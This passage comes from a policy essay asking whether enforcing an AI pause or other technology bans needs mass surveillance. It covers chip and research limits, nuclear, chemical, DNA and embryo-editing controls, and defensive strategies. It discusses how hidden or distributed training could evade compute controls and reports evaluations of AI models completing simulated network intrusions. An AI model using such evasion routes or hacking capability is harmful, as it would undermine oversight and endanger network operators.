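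PauseAI also considers controlling software, including on private computers. It suggests that governments could use the mechanisms that enforce laws against making, distributing and possessing child sexual abuse images to control dangerous AI software. Police enforce those laws without watching everyone. They act on reports from online services and informants, and search suspects' devices. But the images still circulate widely, so a similar ban on AI software would be far from reliable. If one surviving copy of a model could cause a catastrophe, that level of enforcement would not be enough.

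### Does restricting research mean policing speech?

Because better algorithms weaken any limit on chips, the MIRI treaty would also restrict four kinds of research:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI
- ways of training outside monitored facilities, including across many sites
- more efficient AI chips
- better ways to manufacture them

Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, would remain legal if it did not advance general capabilities. A division of the treaty organisation would decide which restricted research to prohibit and which to allow under monitoring.

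Barnett expected such restrictions to require unprecedented monitoring and to suppress free speech. He was right about speech, since Scher and colleagues would forbid people to publish, teach or fund prohibited research, or to help others with it. Under their proposal, a lecturer who explained a new, more efficient training method to a class could be breaking the law.

The monitoring would be much narrower than he predicted, at least at first. An agency in each country would keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, explain the rules and impose penalties. American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do restricted research, keep track of where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers could get asylum.

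How many people this affects depends on who could make an important discovery. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and say the group critical to frontier development is commonly thought to number in the hundreds. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. A state can track groups of that size without watching the public. But between a few million and tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI, and Barnett was concerned about small experiments and ideas that people share online. To catch an anonymous post, the authorities would have to monitor forums and code-sharing sites, or make the companies that run them do it.

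Governments have restricted technical speech before. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment somebody creates it, even if that person has never worked for the government. A 1951 law lets agencies forbid inventors to disclose or use their own inventions. The courts have never settled whether the nuclear rule is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case.

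These laws coexisted with an open society, which counts against the idea that any ban on research leads to a police state. But a person who learns how a hydrogen bomb works still needs plutonium or enriched uranium, whereas a person who learns a better AI training method may be able to try it at once on a small scale. Encryption is a closer comparison to AI research. The United States treated it as a weapon for export purposes until 1996, and by then people all over the world were using encryption programs such as PGP.

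But *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, points out that the research ban doesn't have to keep every secret, because its purpose is to slow progress. Most researchers don't want to break the law, and the few who do would have to work without funding or respectable colleagues. That would probably slow them a great deal, even if nobody reads their messages.

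This defence is weaker against sudden breakthroughs. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress. They also worry that a few researchers with common hardware might develop a different kind of AI, and concede that this would be hard to detect. A government could slow research by policing professional researchers, but preventing every breakthrough would require something much closer to what Barnett described.

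### From 100,000 chips to 16

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 100,000 H100-equivalents to train today, and better algorithms reduce the number needed by a constant factor each year. If the training run stays the same length, the number falls as follows.

| H100-equivalents needed | Years at a 1.5-fold yearly gain | Years at a threefold gain | Years at a sixfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5.5 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
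| 1,000 | 11 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 17 | 6.3 | 3.9 |
| 16 | 21 | 8.0 | 4.9 |
| 0.2 (one top gaming card) | 32 | 12 | 7.3 |

Scher and colleagues use the threefold rate, and the 1.5-fold rate matches the slower estimate of one halving every 20 months. The sixfold rate shows what might happen if progress sped up, for instance because AI systems did more of the research. The last row extrapolates a long way at any of these rates, and the trends may not hold that far, because a gaming card has too little memory for much of what large clusters do and some algorithmic gains appear only in large runs.

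At a threefold annual gain in algorithmic efficiency, a dangerous run drops below the limit of satellite detection in about two years. Inspectors need to find the old chips only once, however, and the MIRI timetable would have them register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents within two years. A dangerous run would then still need about 11,000 H100-equivalents, or 2,800 at a sixfold annual gain, so a search that started early and kept to the timetable would finish before clusters too small to register could carry out such a run. Hidden chips also typically wear out after a few years, and their owners can't replace them if governments control production.

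The bigger difficulty comes after five to eight years, when the 16 chips that anyone may legally keep become enough to develop dangerous AI. Governments would then have to lower the limit. Scher and colleagues mention 8 H100-equivalents as a possible next step, but if the computing power needed falls threefold a year, that would help for only about another seven and a half months. Still lower limits would begin to cover single chips and then clusters of gaming cards.

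A research ban is meant to prevent this. If it reduced the yearly gain from threefold to 1.5-fold, 16 chips would be enough after 21 years instead of 8. The restrictions on chip design have a similar purpose. Satellites and electricity companies can detect only power, so if new chips did twice as much work per watt, a site using the same 10 megawatts would hold 20,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000.

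Enforcement also depends on how many chips are needed at the start. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their supplement that states could probably find every relevant data centre, with little effect on consumer hardware, as long as a cutting-edge model takes more than 100,000 chips. They warn that plans which begin later would restrict personal freedom more and be more likely to fail. At a threefold gain, each year of delay removes one of the eight years in the example.

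### Training across many sites

All this assumes that a large training run takes place in one building. Developers have usually needed to keep the chips together because they must exchange huge amounts of data, so some proposals would limit how fast chips can communicate. Al Ramiah and colleagues think such limits are becoming less useful. They cite 2025 research in which Google DeepMind trained models over connections with about a hundredth of the usual capacity and got comparable performance.

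Distributed training spreads a run's chips across several sites without reducing the number it needs, so inspectors can no longer count on finding them all in one place. The size of each site becomes more important than the size of the whole run. The MIRI definition of a cluster covers chips in different places that work together, but inspectors would have to discover that the chips were working together. This makes sales records more important and satellites less so, and it explains why distributed training is on the list of restricted research.

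The evidence so far comes from fairly small models. DeepMind's experiments used models with billions of parameters, far fewer than the largest models have. In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model, INTELLECT-1, on data-centre chips on three continents. By the usual rule of thumb, the training took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. The MIRI treaty would have required approval for this training run, which was well below the size it prohibits.

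This work also does not show that gamers could train a frontier model together, as Howard suggested they could. A top gaming card does roughly a fifth of the work of an H100, so matching 100,000 H100s would take about half a million cards, even if home internet connections caused no delay. Somebody would have to recruit the owners, distribute the software and collect the results, and a government could go after those organisers without monitoring each participant. It would need to know what individual gamers were doing only if the number of cards needed fell to a few dozen, few enough for a group of friends to own.

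### Models people have already downloaded

A government may have to monitor private computers much sooner if the danger comes from running a model rather than from training it. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which would take a single H100 GPU some 160 years, but the trained model can run on one H100.

Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that a top gaming card could run small models about as good as the frontier models of six to twelve months earlier. The comparison relied on benchmarks, and small models often do better on benchmarks than in real work, so the practical gap is probably longer. The gap also depends on companies choosing to release their models, so a ban on releases would stop home computers from catching up any further.

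Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, many of them with published weights. They accept that nobody can now stop people from using these models, and try only to prevent large modifications. Their treaty would ban further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP, or 73 days of computing on 16 H100s. Below 10^22 FLOP, people could modify their copies without needing permission. The treaty would limit modification by controlling clusters of chips, without tracking who has downloaded which models.

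This is reasonable only if the models in circulation are not very dangerous. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem able to do much to advance superintelligence. They say that if somebody trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by being run, governments would need more invasive measures to control the running of models as well as their training. Companies have released better models in the more than a year since that judgement.

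If a company published the weights of a dangerous model, a government could order websites to remove it, punish people who shared it and forbid cloud companies to run it. These measures would stop most people, including anybody who needed to run thousands of copies at once, but not someone who had already saved a copy and needed only one good computer. To stop that person reliably, the government would have to know what private computers were running.

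### When enforcement reaches private devices

Enforcement would have to reach private devices once a model that is dangerous simply to run has spread to consumer hardware, or once people can train one on the chips they have at home. The first could happen as soon as somebody publishes the weights, however many chips it took to train them. In the example, the second is about 7 to 12 years away without a research ban, and perhaps 30 with an effective one. Before then, inspectors would have to expand their monitoring from a few giant data centres to every business with a rack of AI chips. This would require a large bureaucracy, but most people would never deal with it.

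Scher and colleagues don't propose going further. They write that if algorithms kept improving, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, that it is unclear whether anyone could monitor them, and that doing so would certainly not be morally desirable. So if a pause starts early and keeps dangerous weights from spreading, the claim that ubiquitous surveillance is necessary is false for at least several years. The claim is much more plausible if a dangerous model is already on people's computers when the pause starts, or if the pause must last indefinitely while algorithms keep improving.

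## Nuclear, chemical and biological controls that stop short of watching everyone

Governments already restrict several dangerous technologies without watching the general public, which suggests that the surveillance argument overstates what enforcement needs. Where a technology has a chokepoint, officials only have to watch the people at that chokepoint. A control that some people evade can still be worth having if each violation does limited damage or the aim is only to delay the technology.

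This objection is only as good as the record of the controls it relies on, and all of them have let something through.

### Nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear facilities to check that countries are not turning civilian material into weapons. In 2024 it applied these inspections, known as safeguards, in 190 states, with a little over 3,000 checks at about 1,300 facilities.

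Nuclear safeguards are mostly accounting. An operator declares how much uranium and plutonium it holds, and inspectors take measurements, check seals and review camera footage to see whether any is missing. They count in "significant quantities". *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) gives the agency's definition as roughly the amount of material at which one can't rule out a state making a bomb, allowing for losses in processing. That is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction.

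Inspectors try to visit often enough that a state could not divert a significant quantity between two visits, so they accept that they may miss smaller amounts. Critics think these amounts are too large. The Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and the US Department of Energy uses a figure of 4 kilograms. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats a proposal to cut the significant quantities for weapons-usable material to about an eighth of their current size. Moore points out that just halving the plutonium figure would mean inspecting about twice as often, which the agency could not easily afford. How much material inspectors accept they may miss therefore depends partly on the agency's budget.

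Iraq showed that counting declared material was not enough. It had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited its research centre at Tuwaitha twice a year. But they saw only the declared facilities, which took up little more than a quarter of the site, according to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992). After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council authorized the agency to visit suspected sites as well as known ones, and Leslie Thorne led one of the inspections that followed.

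The first inspection team found that someone had stripped the suspicious buildings and scattered debris to hide the evidence. At Tarmiya, which Iraq said was a transformer plant, the inspectors noticed a far larger electricity supply than making transformers would need. Veterans of the Manhattan Project then helped identify the equipment as calutrons, machines that separate uranium isotopes with huge magnets. The United States had stopped using them once it had a better method. The second team chased and photographed a convoy of nearly a hundred vehicles carrying the equipment away.

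In July 1991 Iraq admitted to three enrichment methods and nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported. Ten tonnes count as one significant quantity, so Iraq had hidden almost forty. Its declared material was also at risk. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* describes an Iraqi plan to divert its inspected stock of highly enriched uranium just after the routine inspection of November 1990 and have it ready for a weapon by April 1991.

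DFAT, Australia's foreign ministry, explains that the designers of the original safeguards assumed most states could not afford a secret fuel cycle and that outsiders would easily notice one. After Iraq, the IAEA began taking environmental samples and using satellite images. It also drew up the Additional Protocol, a voluntary further agreement with each state. The IAEA's *Strengthening measures* lists the protocol's additions, which include access to every stage from uranium mines to nuclear waste, short-notice access to any building on a nuclear site, and information about who makes and exports sensitive equipment.

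This monitoring grew because the narrower version had missed a weapons programme, and someone who makes the drift claim could cite that growth. After more than 25 years, though, it still applies to the nuclear industry and its suppliers. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) notes that 138 states now have both full safeguards and the protocol. For 75 of them, the IAEA has drawn its "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful use.

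Even thorough inspections leave some doubt, and a control that leaves doubt works only if governments are willing to accept it. In the late 1990s the IAEA reported that it could give no absolute assurance about Iraq, and that how much uncertainty to accept was a policy judgement. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded, partly on the claim that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme, and then found that it had not.

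Iran presents a different problem, because inspectors know that its enriched uranium exists but lack the power to make the government show it to them. Watching ordinary Iranians would not give them that power. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a resolution its board adopted in June, inspectors had gone nearly a year without access to Iran's declared enriched uranium and could not verify that none had gone to weapons. The IAEA has put the highly enriched part at more than 400 kilograms. At 60 percent enrichment, the highest level Iran is known to have produced, that would be nearly ten significant quantities. Israeli and American attacks in June 2025 wrecked the enrichment plants, but much of the uranium probably survived, according to Dawn's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran report uranium stocks* (2026).

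Other governments have gone further than Iraq did. South Africa built seven nuclear devices and had secretly dismantled them by 1991, according to an inspector's account published by SIPRI (2023), a peace research institute in Stockholm. North Korea left the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. But only nine states have nuclear weapons today and, as Bostrom notes, nobody believes that a non-state group has ever had one. The failures have been survivable because each produced a government with a few bombs and a strong fear of retaliation. Such governments are still a serious danger, and more of them would make nuclear war more likely.

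### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the development, production, possession and use of chemical weapons, and nearly every country has joined. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enforces it through declarations and inspections. The treaty sorts chemicals into three lists according to how much legitimate use they have. A country may keep at most one tonne of the chemicals on the strictest list, such as sarin, for purposes like medical research. For those on the loosest list, which industry uses in bulk, a plant has to declare its production only if it makes more than 30 tonnes a year.

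Several thousand industrial sites are open to inspection by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which visits a couple of hundred in a normal year. A member can also demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" anywhere in another member's territory, though none ever has. In 2023 the OPCW confirmed that members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles of chemical weapons, more than 72,000 tonnes.

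This chokepoint is looser than the nuclear one because many of the ingredients have ordinary uses. Chlorine, which waterworks use to purify drinking water, is on none of the lists. The treaty forbids using it as a weapon but doesn't track who has it.

Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attack on the Tokyo subway came two years before the convention took effect. The cult had bought its chemicals through front companies and built a plant to make sarin by the tonne. A treaty based on declarations might not have caught the cult, since it would hardly have declared the plant. But the police had good leads. Sarin had killed seven people in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994, and later that year investigators found traces of it near the cult's compound. The police were about to raid the cult when it attacked the subway. Following up those leads faster might have prevented the attack without watching anyone outside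 the cult.

Syria is the convention's clearest failure since 1997. It joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which left the country by mid-2014. Yet in April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and international investigators held the Syrian government responsible. The government also dropped chlorine on its opponents. Russia ended the investigators' mandate with a veto in the UN Security Council. Since the government fell in December 2024, the OPCW has said that more than 100 sites may have been connected with the weapons programme, far more than Syria had declared.

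These failures were catastrophic for the victims, but other countries could survive them because a nerve agent does not reproduce. The number of deaths depends on how much someone makes and how well they spread it. Removing 1,300 tonnes was worthwhile even though some sarin remained. It would have achieved very little if one hidden canister could have killed a billion people.

### Synthetic DNA

Laboratories usually order synthetic DNA online from specialist companies. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, whose company sells synthetic DNA, describes how these companies screen orders. They compare each sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If something matches, they look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. They monitor only their own customers, who are mostly scientists.

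Companies have mostly done these checks voluntarily. Gammack calls this "largely an honor system", in which a company that skips the checks saves money and may win the orders that others turn away.

American policy on screening synthetic DNA orders has changed direction several times. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces it from voluntary guidance in 2010 to a funding requirement, which an executive order reversed in 2025. The government issued a replacement on 5 November 2026. Federally funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA from approved suppliers, which must verify customers and screen orders, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report that draws on *Science*. The rules take effect in stages over 340 days.

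The U.S. DNA screening policy exempts researchers without federal money, and only Congress can cover them, as NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out. A Senate bill, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, would make screening compulsory for every provider. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for such a law, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. She thinks American rules could spread screening without a treaty, because foreign companies would have to comply to sell in the United States.

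Tests suggest that screening has been unreliable. In a test that Kevin Esvelt's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made public in 2024, 36 of 38 companies shipped orders they should have flagged. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that screening software had missed many toxins redesigned by AI. After an update, the software caught about 97 percent of the designs most likely to work. A law could make companies more diligent, which was the problem in the first test, but someone will also have to keep updating the software as design tools get better.

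Benchtop synthesizers threaten the chokepoint because they let a laboratory make its own DNA without placing an order, so no outside company sees the sequence. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, US guidance is that manufacturers should build in screening that checks each sequence against an up-to-date database before the machine makes it. But the machine's owner, whose sequences it is supposed to check, may have years to tamper with it. The new American policy also applies only to new machines. 王 reports that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University is worried about the many already in use, which manufacturers may offer to buy back but don't have to.

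Governments could still require sellers to vet buyers of these machines, which may work well while the machines are expensive and rare. If the machines become common, authorities that now watch a limited number of companies would have to know what thousands of laboratories are making. That would be the kind of expansion the necessity claim predicts.

Imperfect screening has been tolerable so far mainly because an attacker needs much more than DNA, including practical skill, which Aum lacked. The Decoder writes that AI systems now do better than PhD-level virologists on questions about laboratory procedures, and the open letter warns that the knowledge barrier may erode. Answering questions isn't the same as doing the work, so it is hard to tell how much the barrier has already eroded. As it erodes, preventing an attack depends more on screening, and a system that misses 3 percent of dangerous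 orders is poor protection against a pathogen that could kill hundreds of millions of people.

### Edited embryos

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that any resulting child can pass on the change. The editing tools are cheap and thousands of laboratories have them, so governments have no scarce material to control and rely on law and professional norms instead. In 2020 the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries whose policies they examined prohibit starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with exceptions. The people who could break these bans are mainly those who can combine gene editing with fertility treatment, and their colleagues and ethics committees do most of the monitoring.

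In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Several other scientists had known about his plans, but nobody stopped him. The news came out when a journalist found his entry in a register of clinical trials. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made the practice a specific crime.

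He Jiankui was easy to catch because he wanted credit for the work. A couple and a doctor who wanted only the child could have kept quiet, so other cases can't be ruled out. The world could tolerate the breach because it directly affected only three children (a third was born later), and scientists condemned it instead of competing to repeat it. That restraint may not last, as an American start-up called Preventive raised about $30 million in 2025 to research embryo editing.

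### Would AI be harder to control?

Critics of an AI pause can reply that these controls worked because the inputs were scarce or because people had little to gain by cheating. Few parents have a medical reason to edit an embryo, since they can already avoid passing on most inherited diseases through ordinary embryo testing. Chemical weapons are not much use against an army with masks and protective suits. By contrast, AI could be hugely profitable, and the computing power needed to reach a given capability keeps falling.

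The record supports this reply only when both conditions hold. Governments have wanted nuclear weapons very badly, yet few states have them, partly because enriching uranium is hard. Thorne describes Iraq's programme as large, well organized and well funded. Genome-editing tools are cheap, but the ban has mostly held because the temptation is weak. Frontier AI currently resembles the nuclear case, because the temptation is strong and it requires large numbers of advanced chips, which are scarce.

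None of the four cases combines a strong temptation with cheap inputs. The illegal drug trade combines both, and police don't reliably suppress it even in countries that execute dealers. If a dangerous AI system ever needs only a handful of chips, drug enforcement will be a better guide than the IAEA to controlling it.

Nuclear inputs have also become easier to produce since the 1940s. Centrifuges use far less electricity than the early enrichment plants did, and Thorne warned after Iraq that modern computers and magnets could make even the calutron practical again. But the change took decades, so the IAEA had time to recover from its mistake in Iraq and widen its inspections. Inspectors of AI might have only a few years to adapt.

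Nuclear controls may also have done less to stop the spread of weapons than they are credited with. The Washington Free Beacon's argument that American protection kept allies from building bombs is plausible for Germany and Japan, which have long had the industry to build them. An alliance can remove a country's need for a bomb, but the country would still want the wealth that AI might bring. The more alliances account for nuclear restraint, the less the nuclear record shows about what inspection could do for AI.

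### How much leakage is too much?

Suppose that each year there is a 5 percent chance that somebody breaks a limit on AI badly enough to end the limit. It has a 60 percent chance of lasting ten years, and on average it lasts for 7.6 of them. If the annual chance is 20 percent, the limit has only an 11 percent chance of lasting ten years, but on average it still lasts for 3.6 of them. Someone who wants time for research or negotiation might gladly accept either limit.

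Someone who thinks that the first serious violation would kill everyone, and that the danger will last for generations, cannot accept a 5 percent annual risk of one. At that rate, the chance of getting through 50 years without a violation is about 8 percent. Raising it to 90 percent would mean cutting the annual risk to about 0.2 percent. Nuclear controls have not been nearly that reliable. Within four decades of the Non-Proliferation Treaty taking effect, inspectors had missed Iraq's programme and governments had failed to stop North Korea's.

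This view therefore depends on the chokepoint lasting. Once a violation takes only a few chips that anyone can buy, keeping the annual risk that low requires monitoring a large part of the population.

A company that secretly trained a model slightly above the permitted size would break the rule without necessarily building anything dangerous. Governments can set the limit well below the level they fear, so that small violations don't cause a catastrophe. But a lower limit is harder to enforce, and nobody knows exactly where the dangerous level is.

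| Control | Controlled input | Who is monitored | Known failures | Were they tolerable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | Plutonium and enriched uranium | Nuclear facilities and their suppliers | Iraq before 1991, North Korea, unverified uranium in Iran | So far, because governments with bombs fear retaliation |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Listed chemicals | Chemical plants and military stockpiles | Syria's hidden sarin and its use of chlorine | Not for the victims, but the damage could not spread by itself |
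| DNA synthesis screening | Made-to-order DNA | Customers of DNA companies | Most companies shipped suspicious test orders | So far, because an attack also takes rare skills |
| Ban on heritable genome editing | No scarce material | Scientists and fertility doctors | Three children born in China | Yes for society, because few people were affected |

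## Whether defence can replace prevention

A good defence makes it more tolerable for controls to miss some attackers, because each successful attack does less damage. If masks, clean air and vaccines cut the deaths per pathogen attack from a billion to 100,000, all 8,000 of the would-be attackers in the earlier example could succeed without reaching Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilization, though they would still kill 800 million people.

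The fifth premise of the surveillance argument is that no adequate defence exists. It is hard to assess because it is partly about inventions that nobody has made yet.

### Protective technology first

Bostrom gives defence a role in his principle of differential technological development, which is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. The principle makes sense even if people will eventually invent everything they can, because the order of invention still matters. For example, he would speed up the monitoring of disease outbreaks and the detection of secret weapons programmes, and hold back any form of geoengineering that would let one person drastically alter the climate.

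But he thinks the principle is not enough on its own. Protection may be much harder to invent than the weapon, and sometimes destruction may have the advantage "even at technological maturity", when there is little left to invent. He suggests that nuclear weapons may be such a case. If so, inventing things in a better order would postpone the vulnerable period but not end it. He doesn't estimate how many technologies are like this, so we can't conclude from his argument whether pathogens or hacking tools are among them.

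In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) points out that the danger of a technology depends on what surrounds it. Fire is much easier to deal with in a city that has fire-retardant materials, firefighters and building codes. Whether a virus causes a pandemic depends partly on how well people's immune systems can respond to it. Because people can change these surroundings, an attacker's advantage may be temporary.

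Nielsen also describes a world in which defence would come too late. He imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sand made of magnesium grains thinly coated in oxide. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so nobody there has seen one. But magnesium burns hot enough to break down carbon dioxide and release oxygen, and a person with a little oxygen and a strong spark might set the whole surface alight, though Nielsen says he has not done the detailed calculations. The inhabitants would have no reason to develop firefighting until they understood the chemistry, and by then anyone who understood it could start the fire.

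### The case for defence

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He argued that people stay free more easily where defence is easy, as in mountainous Switzerland, and that technology can create similar conditions elsewhere. He wanted much more investment in defences such as clean indoor air and secure software. An air filter works against a pathogen without anyone needing to know who released it, which is a large advantage over Bostrom's panopticon.

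The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan call their version of defence resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. In their 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they argue that trying to stop dangerous AI from spreading is brittle, because one breakthrough that made training cheap could defeat the whole effort and leave a society that had relied on it with no other protection.

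Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent for relying on defence is the fuzzer, a program that feeds software huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers have found flaws on a superhuman scale for years, and attackers could download these tools as easily as anyone. Defenders still gained more, because they had better access to the software and paid for most of the work. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that 15-year-olds took down major websites in the internet's early years. The precedent is encouraging, but fuzzers only find flaws, whereas AI models can increasingly turn those flaws into attacks as well.

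In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, accepts most of the surveillance argument's starting points. She agrees that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier, that terrorists will attempt them, and that a single attack might kill millions. She also agrees that keeping a fixed capability out of everyone's hands indefinitely would become more and more invasive. She compares this to a world in which a bomb needs less uranium every year, until anyone with a large enough plot of land is a suspect because of the traces of uranium in the soil.

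Toner concludes that governments should use the time before a capability spreads, which she calls an adaptation buffer. When the best closed models can do something dangerous, everyone knows roughly what criminals will soon be able to do, and can prepare. Governments could help power companies rework their security, or stockpile protective equipment. Better forecasts would let them start earlier, and delaying the release of open models would give them more time. So she supports some restrictions, as long as their purpose is delay. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, define the goal similarly, as reducing the expected harm once a given capability has spread to a given extent.

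Nielsen notes that protection is often a public good, which markets undersupply because people benefit whether or not they paid. He thinks neither Bostrom nor Buterin solves this problem, and he considers an AI danger tax, similar to a carbon tax, as one remedy. Kapoor and Narayanan also blame government, because resilience requires legislatures, agencies and local authorities to work together, while a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. They are probably right, but this weakens their case, because a defence that governments are bad at building may not be ready in time.

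### MIRI's objection

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Peter Barnett and Scher (2025), both of MIRI, argue against relying on defence. (Matthew Barnett, who argued against an indefinite pause, is a different person.) They expect that without restrictions terrorists will eventually have access to advanced AI. Threatening retaliation won't deter someone who is willing to die, so a defence-only strategy would have to block attacks in every relevant domain, which they call "a very strong requirement". They expect it to fail for biological weapons in particular, since these look much easier to build than to defend against.

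Barnett and Scher are right that needing an adequate defence in every relevant domain is a strong requirement. If there were ten domains and each had an independent 95 percent chance of getting an adequate defence, the chance that all ten did would be about 60 percent. But a domain is relevant only if attacks there could devastate civilization, and there may be few such domains. Their objection is also to defence on its own, and they agree that strong controls on the supply of dangerous materials would improve its prospects, though they think this would take much more government involvement.

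Barnett and Scher also suggest surveillance as a supplement, and ask whether AI monitors that delete what they have seen could watch for large-scale threats while protecting privacy. Nielsen has a similar idea, "provably beneficial surveillance", which would come with very strong guarantees that it protects liberty while suppressing catastrophic risks. He is surprised that Apple does so little harm with its information about him, which is more than the Stasi had about a typical East German. Neither Nielsen nor Barnett and Scher show that such a system is possible. But a gap in the defences is a reason to consider one, so defence removes the argument for surveillance only if the gaps are small.

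### Cyber security

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the British government's AI Security Institute, measures how much time defenders have before open-weight models catch up with closed ones. It compares GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, with earlier closed models. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

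Later results don't clearly show the gap closing further. Barry's data analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds a lag of 6-7 months for the newer GLM-5.3. The Geek's Russian news report, *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, describes a smaller difference in two tests by the company Vals, which are too few to establish a trend. A DeepSeek model completed 73 percent of the hacking tasks, against 81 percent for an OpenAI model that only trusted partners can use.

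An average can also make an open model look safer than it is. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by AISI and its American counterpart CAISI, found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. But Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. A criminal can afford ten attempts, since AISI estimated that a full-length run with GLM-5.2 cost about $46. However, the simulated network had no active defenders, and its designers had deliberately left a way in.

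Whether half a year is long enough depends on how fast organizations patch their software. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that organizations took about 55 days after a patch was released to fix half of the flaws that attackers were known to be using. About 8 percent were still unpatched after a year. If defenders immediately used a new closed model to find flaws and write patches, and organizations installed the patches at that rate, between about 8 and 50 percent of the flaws would still be unpatched when an equally good open model arrived half a year later. Computers left unpatched are exposed to attacks like the WannaCry worm of May 2017, which infected more than 200,000 computers and disrupted British hospitals two months after Microsoft had released a patch.

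In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at hacking that some people expected a disaster if criminals got hold of it. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, later judged that GLM-5.3 had reached the same level. In early October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights were released, he wrote that little had changed and that an open-weight Mythos would have been more or less fine. "Black October" followed, with a flood of critical vulnerability disclosures and an uptick in reported hacks. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view but says he is nervous about it. He thinks "fine" understated the turbulence, and he takes the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system is working.

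This is some early evidence for resilience, because the damage he describes fell mainly on companies that run large digital products. But GLM-5.3 may not quite match Mythos. If it trails closed models by six to seven months, it is level with those of roughly February or March, shortly before Anthropic's announcement.

AI models may next threaten well-defended networks. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy with no planted route for an attacker. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in every completed run. The newer model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The conditions favoured the attacker. No security team was watching, AISI had switched off one of Windows' main protections for technical reasons, and a misconfigured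 router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026. If open models keep trailing by four to seven months, anyone could have a similar model between January and April 2027. A bank with a competent security team can do a lot to strengthen its defences by then, but a small hospital probably can't, and Kapoor and Narayanan name hospitals among the places most at risk. Still, hospitals and banks have survived serious attacks before, and defenders can learn from one attack before the next. For hacking, the surveillance argument looks weak mainly because many failures of defence are tolerable. It would be much stronger if one attack could cut off a continent's electricity for months.

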